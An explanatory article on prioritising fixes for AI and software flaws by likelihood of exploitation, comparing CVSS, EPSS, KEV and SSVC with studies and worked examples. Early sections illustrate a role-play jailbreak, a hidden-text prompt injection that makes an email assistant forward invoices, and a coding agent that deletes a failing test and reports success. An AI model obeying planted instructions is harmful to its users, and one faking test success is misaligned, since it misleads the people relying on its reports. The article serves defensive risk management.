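# Ranking AI model failures by how likely they are to be exploited

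## Severity, exploitability and the problem of choosing what to fix first

Failure ranking means deciding which known faults of an AI system to fix first. A failure is any behaviour that the system's developer or deployer meant to prevent, whether or not an attacker causes it. Developers learn of failures from their own tests, users and outside researchers, and often have more than they can fix. The risk from a failure depends both on how bad the worst outcome would be and on how likely it is that somebody will exploit the failure, or that ordinary use will trigger it, under the conditions in which the system runs. Developers commonly rank failures by the worst outcome alone. People in software security have struggled with the same choice for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field.

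### What can go wrong

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a phishing email, then write it when the user asks for the same email as a prop in a play about a con artist. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the system's primary user.

In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the system will read. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction in white text to forward the user's last ten invoices to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. NIST explains that this can happen because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text in a document can work as a command. The attack often harms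 the user, who did nothing unusual.

Misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user during normal work, doesn't require an attacker. For example, a programmer asks a coding agent to get a failing test to pass, and the agent deletes the test and reports success. "Exploited" is the wrong word for a case like this because ordinary use triggered the failure.

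### Four things that are easy to run together

The email assistant example helps separate four terms. Severity is how much harm the failure would cause if it happened. Here, that is the harm to the user from a stranger having ten invoices. Exploitability is how feasible the attack is in this deployment. It depends on whether an outsider can get a message to the assistant, and on whether the hidden line works half the time or once in five hundred attempts. Exposure is how often the system encounters inputs or people that could trigger the failure, which for this assistant depends on how much mail from strangers it reads. Exploitation is the actual use of the failure against a real system.

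If the same assistant were restricted to mail from inside the company, the severity of losing the invoices would be the same, but exploitability and exposure would both be much lower. A severity rating for the model alone would not reflect this difference.

Software security has had to distinguish carefully between exploitable and exploited flaws. Guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, counts a flaw as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission, or tried to. Failed attempts count, including attacks on decoy machines, but scanning for the flaw, security research and proofs of concept (code that demonstrates the attack) do not. CISA adds that publishing a proof of concept can make exploitation more likely but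 does not show that it has happened or will. By that standard, a jailbreak that a company's own testers find in the laboratory is evidence only of exploitability.

Published severity ratings do not always separate severity from exploitability. Microsoft rates a prompt injection that lets an attacker take another user's data as Critical if the victim need not do anything, and as Important if the victim has to click. The stolen data could be identical in both cases, but the attack is easier when no click is needed. Such a rating is fine on its own, but a team that multiplies it by an estimate of likelihood will count ease of attack twice. The same classification gives no severity grade to an injection that only changes what the model writes. Microsoft treats that as a content issue and assesses it separately, so many jailbreaks would fall outside the scale.

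### Risk as probability times harm

The usual way to put the pieces together is a product. CMS's *Assessing vulnerability risks with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2023), written for security officers at the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the standard definition:

Risk = likelihood × impact

Impact is the harm, and likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period. Exploitability and exposure both affect the likelihood, and past exploitation is evidence about it.

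Suppose a bank finds two failures in its AI systems. The first is in the treasury department's internal agent, which can move money between accounts but skips the approval step when given a certain long, unusual prompt. The loss could reach $5 million, but only six employees can type to the agent and it reads nothing from outside, so the bank estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploitation in the next month. The second is in the bank's public chatbot, which refunds fees to any customer who claims that a supervisor has already agreed. Staff would probably notice after about $20,000 of bad refunds, and the bank estimates a 60% chance that customers will find the trick and spread it within the month.

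- Treasury agent: 0.0001 × $5,000,000 = $500
- Refund chatbot: 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000

Ranking by severity puts the treasury failure first, because it is 250 times as severe as the refund failure, but the refund failure has 24 times the expected loss.

The second ordering is better, but it depends on an unreliable estimate of how likely the treasury attack is. The two failures swap places once that likelihood passes 0.24%, or about 1 in 400, and few people can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 400 by intuition. If the bank later connects the treasury agent to incoming email, the old estimate no longer holds. Each estimate therefore applies only to a particular deployment at a particular time, and somebody has to revise it when either changes. Average loss may also be the wrong measure when the worst case is catastrophic.

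When a failure doesn't involve an attacker, its likelihood depends on the failure rate per task and the number of tasks. If a coding agent deletes an inconvenient test once in 10,000 tasks, a team that gives it 20 tasks a day will see this about once every 500 days, while a company that gives it 50,000 will see it about five times a day.

### Why not fix everything?

Teams need to rank failures because they cannot fix them all. The best evidence for this comes from software. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports a finding by the security firm Kenna Security and the research firm Cyentia Institute, which tracked open vulnerabilities at hundreds of companies. The median company fixed 15.5% of them a month, and a quarter of companies fixed less than 6.6%. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8* gives the median as about 15%,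 up from 10% in earlier volumes.

A company that fixes 15.5% of its backlog each month would need about four months to halve it, and one that fixes 6.6% would need more than ten. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that no new flaws arrive. Jacobs and colleagues count 25,068 newly published vulnerabilities in 2022, 24.3% more than the year before.

More recent figures do not suggest that the problem has eased, even for flaws that attackers are known to use. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of exploited flaws in the previous year, and that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. According to the security vendor Tenable, organisations had fully fixed 38% a year earlier.

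These rates are for software patches, so the 15% figure does not measure how often AI developers fix jailbreaks. AI developers probably also have limited capacity for fixes, and jailbreaks may well be harder to fix. NIST wrote in March 2025 that models remained highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection despite a growing number of defences, and suggested designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. Developers following that advice might fix the email assistant by removing its ability to forward attachments rather than by changing the model. This still takes engineering time and removes a useful feature, so they would still have to choose which failures to fix first.

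### The tools software security uses

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of a known software vulnerability, used so that everyone who writes about a flaw or scans for it can refer to the same one.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and under its current versions a score of 9 or more counts as critical. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes "base" scores, which describe a flaw's innate characteristics and leave out any one organisation's circumstances and changes in the threat. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". It also says that analysts score a vulnerability 10 when it is published without details, so a top score can reflect missing information. Base scores partly account for how hard an attack is, for example by considering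 the privileges it requires, but they are a poor guide to which flaws attackers go on to use.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model that estimates the probability of exploitation activity against a CVE anywhere in the world in the next 30 days. A high score therefore does not mean that a given company is about to be attacked. To contrast EPSS with CVSS, CMS asks whether a flaw with a CVSS severity of 4.3 and an 87% chance of exploitation should be fixed before one with a severity of 9.8 and a 0.08% chance. EPSS covers only flaws that have a CVE, so it excludes AI failures that have not been given one.

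CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists vulnerabilities with reliable evidence of exploitation. CISA also requires each one to have a CVE and a clear remedy. The catalogue records past exploitation and contains no forecasts.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score. In CISA's (2022) version, an analyst determines whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether success gives partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to an organisation's mission and to public well-being. The answers lead to one of four results: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend or Act. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, can automate the attack and can gain total control, and the affected system is highly important, the result is Act, which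 means fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

US federal policy has moved in this direction. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that bases patching priorities on four facts: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* that the most dangerous combinations carry a three-day deadline, while some low-risk flaws can wait for a system's next major upgrade. Agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, and the new deadlines will bind in every case from about 7 December 2026. In September CISA (2026) announced the end of its weekly CVSS-based bulletin.

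### Telling a good ranking from a bad one

Any of these tools can serve as a rule for choosing what to fix, and Jacobs and colleagues use three measures to compare such rules. Effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selects for fixing. Efficiency, or precision, is the share of the selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selected.

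Suppose a company knows of 1,000 flaws, and over the next month attackers somewhere exploit 150 of them. The company's rule selects 100 flaws to fix, and 60 of those turn out to be among the 150. Effort is 100 out of 1,000, efficiency 60 out of 100, and coverage 60 out of 150. Other choices from the same list would have come out like this:

| What the company fixes | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
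|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 flaws its rule selects | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| 100 flaws at random (on average) | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| All 1,000 flaws | 100% | 15% | 100% |
| A single flaw, correctly chosen | 0.1% | 100% | 0.7% |

It is easy to reach 100% efficiency by fixing almost nothing, or 100% coverage by fixing everything. The random row is the baseline to beat, and its efficiency is the share of all flaws that attackers exploit. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that organisations with small budgets may prefer efficiency, while those with larger budgets may accept some wasted work for better coverage.

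These measures don't account for harm, so the 90 exploited flaws that the rule missed count equally, whether they caused a nuisance or a bankruptcy. The measures also depend on knowing which flaws attackers used. Networks of sensors supply much of that information for software. An AI developer would need a similar source of information about jailbreaks. For misaligned behaviour, the developer would have to count failures that ordinary use triggered.

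The software record is the place to start because it shows how far severity scores can mislead and how much better a statistical model can do when it has data. An AI team then has to describe each failure together with the deployment it occurs in, and estimate how likely it is. For a jailbreak, the team asks what it gives an attacker and how hard it is to use, and looks at records of real attacks. For a failure with no attacker, the team works out how often normal use will produce it. The team can then combine likelihood with harm, decide which failures are too severe to rank low even if they are unlikely, and check the resulting order against what happens.

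## What severity scores say about later exploitation

Since the early 2010s, researchers have compared CVSS severity scores with records of attacks to test whether attackers mostly use severe flaws, which would make severity a good basis for ranking. They found that attackers do use high-scoring flaws more often than others, but that other information predicts exploitation much better than the scores do.

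### Inside a base score

FIRST, an association of security response teams, owns and maintains CVSS. Under version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Four concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network or needs physical access (attack vector), whether it needs special conditions (attack complexity), what privileges the attacker must already have, and whether a user has to do something. Three concern how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component (scope).

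Each answer has a number attached, and the security vendor Sophos describes how the calculation combines these numbers into an impact score and an exploitability score. For a flaw whose damage stays within one component, the formulas are:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a ceiling of 10 (and 0 if there is no impact)

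A flaw scores 9.8 if an outsider can use it over the internet to gain full control of a system, without special conditions, privileges or help from a user. Its three impact values are 0.56 each, which gives an impact of 5.87. Its exploitability values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives 3.89. The base score is their sum, rounded up. If the victim has to click on something, the last exploitability value drops to 0.62 and the base score to 8.8.

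The formula adds impact and exploitability, whereas risk is likelihood multiplied by harm. A flaw with the same impact that needs physical access, special conditions, administrator rights and a cooperative victim has an exploitability of only 0.12, but its base score is still 6.0 because impact alone contributes 5.87. Multiplying by such a small likelihood would bring the risk close to zero. The exploitability metrics measure only the technical difficulty of the attack. They leave out whether the software is popular, whether criminals have a tool for the attack, and whether anyone wants what it would give them.

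FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4, fixes the base score by design, using characteristics that are constant over time and the reasonable worst-case impact across different environments. If a flaw has a base score of 7.5 on Monday and somebody publishes a tool on Friday that lets anyone exploit it with one command, the base score is still 7.5, because the analyst would give the same answers to the questions that determine it.

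CVSS has other metrics for this purpose. FIRST (2019) describes a "temporal" group for characteristics that change over time, which version 4 replaces with "threat" metrics, and an "environmental" group for a particular user's circumstances. But NVD publishes only the base metrics, so users have to supply the rest. In version 3.1, supplying them would also change the score little. A published, working exploit doesn't change the score, and the absence of any known exploit multiplies it by 0.91, lowering a 9.8 to 9.0.

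### Borrowing a method from cancer research

The best-known test of CVSS against real attacks is Allodi and Massacci's *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013). It adapts the case-control method that doctors used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. A case-control study starts with people who have a disease and checks whether a suspected risk factor was more common among them than among similar people without the disease. Here the cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks, and the suspected risk factor was a high CVSS score.

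They compared these with three other collections: all 49,599 vulnerabilities then in the NVD, 8,122 with a published proof of concept, and 114 that criminals had built into "exploit kits", ready-made attack packages sold on the black market.

A plain comparison could mislead, since Symantec might not monitor rare software, or might have detected attacks better in some years than in others. The researchers therefore drew random samples of vulnerabilities that resembled the exploited ones. Their main samples matched the exploited vulnerabilities on type of impact, and other samples also controlled for year and software. They repeated each draw 400 times and reported medians.

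In Allodi and Massacci's main NVD sample, Symantec had recorded attacks on 48 of the 960 vulnerabilities that scored 6 or more (5%) and 4 of the 289 that scored less (1.4%). About three quarters of the vulnerabilities without recorded attacks also scored 6 or more, so the threshold ruled out few of them. The journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), concluded that fixing a vulnerability just because it has a high CVSS score is equivalent to picking at random.

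Whether a vulnerability was in an exploit kit or had a published proof of concept was a better predictor of attacks than its severity score. Symantec had seen attacks on 76% of the vulnerabilities in exploit kits, compared with 2% of those that had neither a kit nor a published proof of concept. Among vulnerabilities in kits, the share attacked differed by 62 percentage points between those with high or medium scores and those with low scores, though only ten had low scores. Among those with a proof of concept, the difference was 10.5 points.

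The 2013 version also suggests why the score predicted so little. Almost every vulnerability, exploited or not, had an exploitability subscore between 8 and 10, so the part of CVSS that should have helped most barely varied. For example, attackers could reach 97% of the exploited vulnerabilities over a network, but they could also reach 87% of all vulnerabilities that way.

Impact differed more. Of the exploited flaws, 52% could cause complete loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with 20% of all flaws. Flaws of medium complexity and high impact made up 32.5% of the exploited group but under 8% of the NVD, so attackers also seemed willing to work harder for a larger reward. When a flaw was easy to use, its impact made no clear difference. Severity therefore has some connection with exploitation.

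The Symantec records mostly reflect mass attacks on ordinary customers, so they would miss many attacks aimed at a single organisation. They also show whether an attack occurred but not how often. The study used version 2 of CVSS, and version 3 may have done better, since the University of Trento credits the research with influencing it.

### The same budget spent two ways

Jacobs and colleagues ran that check with CVSS version 3 scores. They took the vulnerabilities published by 1 December 2022, looked at which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days, and compared CVSS with the third version of EPSS, which is trained on data about past attacks. *Introducing EPSS v4*, a March 2025 post by Empirical Security, the company that now supports EPSS, repeats the check with newer data.

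Dividing coverage by effort gives the gain over random choice. A team that fixes a random 15% of all flaws will on average fix 15% of the exploited ones, for a gain of 1.

| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | CVSS 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% | 2.2 |
| December 2022 | EPSS v3, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% | 6.0 |
| December 2022 | CVSS 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | 1.4 |
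| December 2022 | EPSS v3, same coverage | 7.3% | 82% | 11 |
| 2025 post | CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 1.5 |
| 2025 post | EPSS v4, same coverage | 6% | about 75% | 12 |

When limited to 28,000 fixes, a team using the CVSS rule would have missed two thirds of the flaws that attackers later exploited, while one using the EPSS rule would have missed a tenth. To catch about 82% of them, a team would have to fix just under 14,000 flaws by following EPSS or 110,000 by following CVSS, which few organisations could manage.

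Gains are only comparable at similar levels of effort. No rule can cover more than 100% of the exploited flaws, so the highest possible gain falls as effort rises. At 15% effort the maximum is 6.7, which EPSS nearly reached. At 58.1% effort it is 1.7, so even a perfect rule would show only a small gain.

The figure of 2.2 may also overstate the gain from CVSS. Gain should equal efficiency divided by the share of all flaws that attackers exploited, which was about 4% in December 2022. This formula works for EPSS, for which Jacobs and colleagues report an efficiency of 24.1%, giving a gain of about 6. For CVSS they report 6.1%, which gives only about 1.5. The discrepancy may be because the two calculations cover different sets of flaws, since the NVD had version 3 scores for only 118,087 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities. Either figure is well below the gain for EPSS.

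A much cruder rule, which uses a single fact about each flaw, also did better than the strict CVSS cutoff. The rule is to fix every flaw that allows code execution, meaning that an attacker can run programs of their choice on the victim's machine. It took 17% effort and reached 48% coverage with 11.4% efficiency, a gain of 2.8.

The people who build EPSS made these comparisons and measured success with the kind of attack data that EPSS learns from, which probably favours EPSS to some extent. This matters less when comparing CVSS with random choice. The Trento data, collected a decade earlier from a different source, support a similar conclusion about that comparison.

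### How "random" fits with a gain of two

Using the same measures for both results removes most of the apparent conflict between a gain of about 2 and the claim that CVSS is no better than picking at random.

Allodi and Massacci's counts before matching also show a gain. Of the 49,599 vulnerabilities in the NVD, 7,026 (14%) scored 9 or more, and these included 612 of the 1,277 exploited ones (48%). That is a gain of 3.4, higher than the 2022 figure. With a cutoff of 6, a team would have fixed 56% of all vulnerabilities to cover 79% of the exploited ones. That gain of 1.4 is almost the same as for the "CVSS 7 or more" rule in 2022 and 2025.

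The main result looks weaker partly because it uses the lower cutoff. In the matched sample, 77% of vulnerabilities scored 6 or more. A rule that selects 77% of vulnerabilities cannot have a gain above 1.3, and this one had a gain of about 1.2.

Allodi and Massacci also measured the effect as a difference of 3.5 percentage points. This difference had to be small because exploitation was rare in the sample, but 5% is 3.6 times 1.4%, which looks like a strong effect. They compared the 3.5 points with the 43% reduction in deaths from wearing a seat belt, but that is a proportional reduction, so the two figures are not comparable. A team with a backlog also needs to know how many fixes it would take to catch the exploited flaws, and the low cutoff performs badly on that measure.

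The difference also depends on the choice of controls. When the sample included only software that appeared in Symantec's records, the difference rose to 8.5 points in favour of the high and medium scores. When the researchers matched the software one to one and used only flaws from 2009 to 2012, it reversed, and low-scoring flaws were more likely to be attacked, by about 20 points. They warn that matching on software added a lot of noise, partly because one flaw in a shared component such as a browser engine can affect several products. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that severity scores are misleading, but it suggests that the advantage of high scores is not robust and may come partly from differences between products.

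CVSS also predicts exploitation poorly when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on any one cutoff. This area is roughly a rule's average efficiency across all levels of coverage. A random order would score about the share of flaws that attackers exploit, here 0.03 to 0.04. Jacobs and colleagues report 0.051 for CVSS and 0.78 for EPSS v3.

Severity scores predict exploitation only weakly. A team that knows nothing else should prefer fixing flaws scored 9.8 to fixing flaws picked at random, and can expect to catch perhaps 1.5 to 3.5 times as many exploited flaws with the same number of fixes. It should also expect more than 90% of those fixes to go to flaws with no recorded attacks.

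### Four systems and 600 vulnerabilities

Adding a second or third scoring system does not necessarily make it clear which vulnerabilities will be exploited. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied four systems to 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024: CVSS, EPSS, CISA's version of SSVC, and the Exploitability Index, which combines a neural network's analysis of a flaw's description with the product's history of exploitation.

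Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four scoring systems. Ties made the rankings even less useful, since a team asking for the top 20 by CVSS would have received 198 vulnerabilities.

The researchers also sorted the scores into bands and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. These low values are partly an effect of the method. Most EPSS probabilities are close to 0, while most CVSS scores are in the upper half of the scale, so the two would rarely land in the same band even if they ranked every flaw in the same order. Comparing the rankings is fairer, and CVSS rankings had a weak to moderate correlation with those of both EPSS and the Exploitability Index, about what one would expect if severity carried a little information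 about exploitation.

Some disagreement is also appropriate, because the systems assess different things. Thirteen of the 600 vulnerabilities were in CISA's KEV catalogue. SSVC put all 13 in its top category when the affected system was highly important to the organisation, but none of them when its importance was low. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging the scores, because the systems assess different things and an average would not represent any of them.

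They criticise EPSS most harshly. Of the 13 exploited vulnerabilities, 12 had CVSS scores of 7 or more, while EPSS put nine below 10% and had not yet scored three others. Across all 1,226 entries in the KEV catalogue, they found that only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 50% in any monthly snapshot before CISA listed them. Another 22.4% had no earlier score.

CVSS would still have been an inefficient way to find these flaws. More than half of the 600 vulnerabilities scored 7 or more, so a team would have had to fix over 300 to catch those 12. Only three of the 13 scored 9 or more. The 50% threshold for EPSS is also high for a rare event. The EPSS rule that reached 82% coverage in December 2022 used a threshold of 8.8%. Still, a team can't use EPSS to prioritize a flaw that has no score, and a flaw that attackers use before its EPSS score is high counts as a miss.

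### A measure of severity, used as a measure of risk

Defenders of CVSS can reply that it was never designed to predict exploitation, and FIRST agrees. Its version 3.1 user guide has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", which FIRST listed first among the changes in that version. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, an explanation of the change by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, warns against using CVSS as the only tool for assessing risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding threat and environmental information to the base score.

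This is a fair defence of the specification, but it doesn't help organisations that rank by base score, which official rules encouraged for years. In its guidance on automated security checks, which Allodi and Massacci quote, NIST told organisations to use base scores to help decide which known flaws to fix first. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) describes a stricter rule in PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. The standard set a hard threshold for patching at a CVSS score of 4, the start of the "medium" band.

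Allodi points out in a doctoral thesis that ranking flaws by severity gives the same order as ranking them by expected harm only if every flaw is equally likely to be attacked. Attack records show that this is far from true.

Users also had few alternatives. The NVD supplied free base scores for most known flaws, while daily EPSS scores began only in January 2021, according to Empirical Security. The US government required CVSS to be used in setting federal patching priorities until June 2026.

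### Severity scales for AI repeat the design

Companies that rate flaws in AI systems have largely kept the same approach. The software company Red Hat grades security flaws in the AI models it provides as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical. It bases the grade on a technical analysis of the flaw, and its policy excludes the current threat level. Red Hat says it will not change a grade if somebody later releases an exploit. If a flaw let outsiders read other users' conversations with a model, and a working attack spread on social media a month after Red Hat graded it, the grade would stay the same even though the chance of harm might be much higher.

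Red Hat has argued publicly that CVSS does not equal risk. A stable severity grade is still useful because customers can compare flaws without checking for daily changes. The problem arises when a team uses the grade to decide which flaws to work on first.

Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit when it assesses severity, but does not specify how much weight this gets. It sets a minimum standard for some attacks. For example, an attack that infers facts about a model's training data counts only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the answer. Both are judgements about whether an attack is feasible, and the published scale does not account for evidence that attackers are using it.

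The two scales can also give very different grades to similar failures. Red Hat rates data poisoning through malicious fine-tuning as Low. Microsoft rates poisoning as Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or produces content for them, and as Low if only the attacker sees the results. The companies may have different products in mind, but a team could put a poisoned model at the top or bottom of its list depending on which scale it borrowed.

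Red Hat's scale, like Microsoft's, would leave many jailbreaks ungraded, because Red Hat classes harmful content as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. A developer who adopts one of these scales would therefore need another way to assess jailbreaks. The developer would also need a separate, dated record of whether anyone is exploiting each failure, and a rule for updating it.

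## How exploit prediction models are built and where they fail

EPSS outperformed CVSS because its developers built it from records of attacks. They matched those records to descriptions of the flaws, fitted a statistical model to the matched data, and used it to forecast attacks on every published flaw. Most of the model's weaknesses come from the attack records.

### Turning sensor alerts into labels

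A prediction model is trained on labels, the known outcomes it learns to predict. For version 3 of EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues got them from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation, which all run worldwide networks of sensors. Some sensors are intrusion detection systems, which compare network traffic with signatures, the patterns of particular attacks. Others are honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. When traffic matches the signature for a CVE, the sensor logs the CVE and the date. The developers combine these logs into a daily yes-or-no label for each CVE.

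Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors logged 6.4 million of these flaw-days, involving 12,243 of the 192,035 published CVEs (6.4%). The attacked flaws averaged more than 500 days of activity each, and nearly 8,000 had activity in December 2022 alone, so attackers evidently keep returning to the same flaws.

### Describing each flaw

Features are the facts about a flaw that the model uses to make a forecast. Version 3 has 1,477 of them:

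| What the features describe | Number |
|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 |
| Type of weakness | 188 |
| Keywords in the description, such as "code execution" | 147 |
| References listed with the CVE | 17 |
| CVSS base metrics | 15 |
| Presence in security testing tools and scanners | 4 |
| Published exploit code | 3 |
| Presence on public lists, including the KEV catalogue | 3 |
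| Mentions on Twitter in the past 7, 30 and 90 days | 3 |
| Age of the CVE | 1 |

Jacobs and colleagues started with 28,724 features and dropped the rarest. They included vendors because they suspected that attackers prefer widely used products. The features also include the CVSS metrics, so EPSS uses severity information where it helps.

Many features are fixed, but some can change from day to day. If someone publishes an exploit on GitHub on Tuesday, the feature for GitHub code changes from 0 to 1, and the flaw's score can rise the next day.

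The developers measured each feature's influence with SHAP values, which divide each forecast among the features behind it. As a group, the features for published exploit code had the most influence. The most influential single feature was the number of references listed with the CVE. People may write more about flaws that interest attackers, so this doesn't mean that references cause attacks.

### Fitting and testing the model

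Version 3 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a flaw, such as whether exploit code exists and whether the flaw is more than a year old, and outputs a number. The first tree makes rough forecasts, the second is built to correct the first's errors, the third to correct the errors that remain, and so on for 65 rounds. The final forecast combines all the trees. This method can capture how factors interact, for example if published code matters a lot for a popular product and hardly at all for an obscure one. Jacobs and colleagues also tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, but it did slightly worse on the same data.

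They split the data by time, training the final model on a year of records ending on 31 October 2022, a month before the December 2022 test that compared it with CVSS. A random split would have included later records in the training data that aren't available when making a real forecast.

The test covered old and new flaws together, and most of the flaws attacked that December had probably been under attack for a long time. A model can do well on such a test by recognising long-standing targets, even if it is much worse at predicting which new flaws attackers will use.

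### Five versions since 2019

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, designed the first version to run in a spreadsheet. They studied 25,159 flaws published over two years, of which attackers had exploited 921 within 12 months of publication. Their model, a logistic regression, adds up points for 16 features and converts the total into a probability:

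Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Every flaw starts with a score of −6.18. Suppose a flaw is in a Microsoft product (+2.44), can be exploited remotely (+0.23) and allows code execution (+0.57). References add 1.01 times the natural logarithm of one plus their number, so three references add 1.40. The total is −1.54, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. If somebody publishes exploit code, the score rises by 1.50 and the probability rises to 49%. If the exploit also appears in a ready-made attack tool, the score rises by 2.00 and the probability reaches 88%.

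Anyone could follow this calculation and apply it to a flaw that had no CVE. But users told the developers that a first-year forecast was of little use because they were usually deciding what to fix in the next round of patches, so Version 2 forecast the next 30 days. It also moved scoring to a central system that collected data and updated scores daily. This allowed a more complex model with 1,164 features, but users could no longer score unpublished flaws themselves.

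For version 3, users wanted fewer false alarms, and the developers found more organisations willing to share attack data. By 2025, version 3 had become slightly less accurate, according to Empirical Security. Version 4 dropped sources that had stopped updating and added web discussions. It also added records of malware and detections on individual computers, so it depended less on network traffic.

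EPSS V5, the latest version, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports better detection of exploit code, better calibration, and scores for more than 318,000 CVEs. It also says that Anthropic had recommended EPSS to teams preparing for a surge of vulnerabilities found with AI.

The usual measure of progress is the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Version | Released | Area, December 2022 data | Area, May 2026 data |
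|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 0.30 | |
| 2 | 2022 | 0.43 | |
| 3 | 2023 | 0.78 | |
| 4 | 2025 | | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2026 | | 0.63 |

CVSS scored 0.05 on the 2022 data. The two columns are not comparable, because exploited flaws made up a smaller share of the 2026 data and the attack records had changed. A random order would have scored about 0.04 in 2022 and 0.025 in 2026. Version 1 was also at a disadvantage in the 2022 test because its developers had designed it to forecast a different period.

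A new version of a prediction model can change a flaw's score even if nothing happens to the flaw. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5613*, which tracks one flaw's scores, shows a rise from 0.09% to 0.69% on the day version 5 came out, and its *CVE-2026-5213* shows another flaw rising from 0.04% to 0.71% the same day. Both scores are still low, but a team that fixes everything above 0.5% would have had two more flaws to fix. Teams that use a fixed threshold need to check it whenever the model changes.

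### What a probability adds to a ranking

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so attackers should later target about one in ten of the flaws with a score of 10%. Jacobs and colleagues grouped flaws by score and plotted the predicted rate of attack against the observed rate. The points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration.

They also reported a Brier score of 0.0162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for none. For a forecast of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the attack happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

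Attackers targeted about 4% of flaws that month. Giving every flaw a 4% chance would have been perfectly calibrated and earned a Brier score of about 0.04, but it would not have helped anyone choose what to fix. EPSS scored 0.0162, roughly 60% lower, which is a good result. This comparison is fairer than calling 0.0162 objectively very low, as Jacobs and colleagues do, because any forecast of a rare event can get a low score.

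Calibrated probabilities can be combined, unlike severity scores. Suppose a server has three flaws with EPSS scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. If attacks on them are independent, the chance that attackers will target at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.16

The same three flaws might have CVSS scores of 9.8, 7.5 and 5.3, but the chance of an attack can't be calculated from those scores. Probabilities can also be multiplied by an estimate of harm, as in the bank example.

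Attacks may not be independent, since one criminal group might add all three exploits to the same tool. If attackers used the two less likely flaws only alongside the first, the chance that at least one flaw is exploited would be 10%. If they never used two in the same month, it would be 17%. Assuming independence makes little difference for three flaws, but it could matter a lot for a server with hundreds.

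The 16% also covers attacks anywhere in the world, so the chance of an attack on this server may be far lower. Tenable's *EPSS shows strong performance in predicting exploits* reports that in a 2024 study of more than 100,000 organisations by Cyentia Institute and FIRST, fewer than 5% of the exploits reached more than one organisation in ten. To estimate its own risk from an EPSS score, a company has to consider whether attackers can reach the affected system and whether they would want to.

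### What the attack records leave out

The labels count exploitation attempts, even if they fail or the target doesn't have the flaw. Jacobs and colleagues can't distinguish criminals from researchers testing systems, although they believe researchers account for little of the activity. A flaw that every company has patched could keep a high score as long as automated tools keep trying to exploit it.

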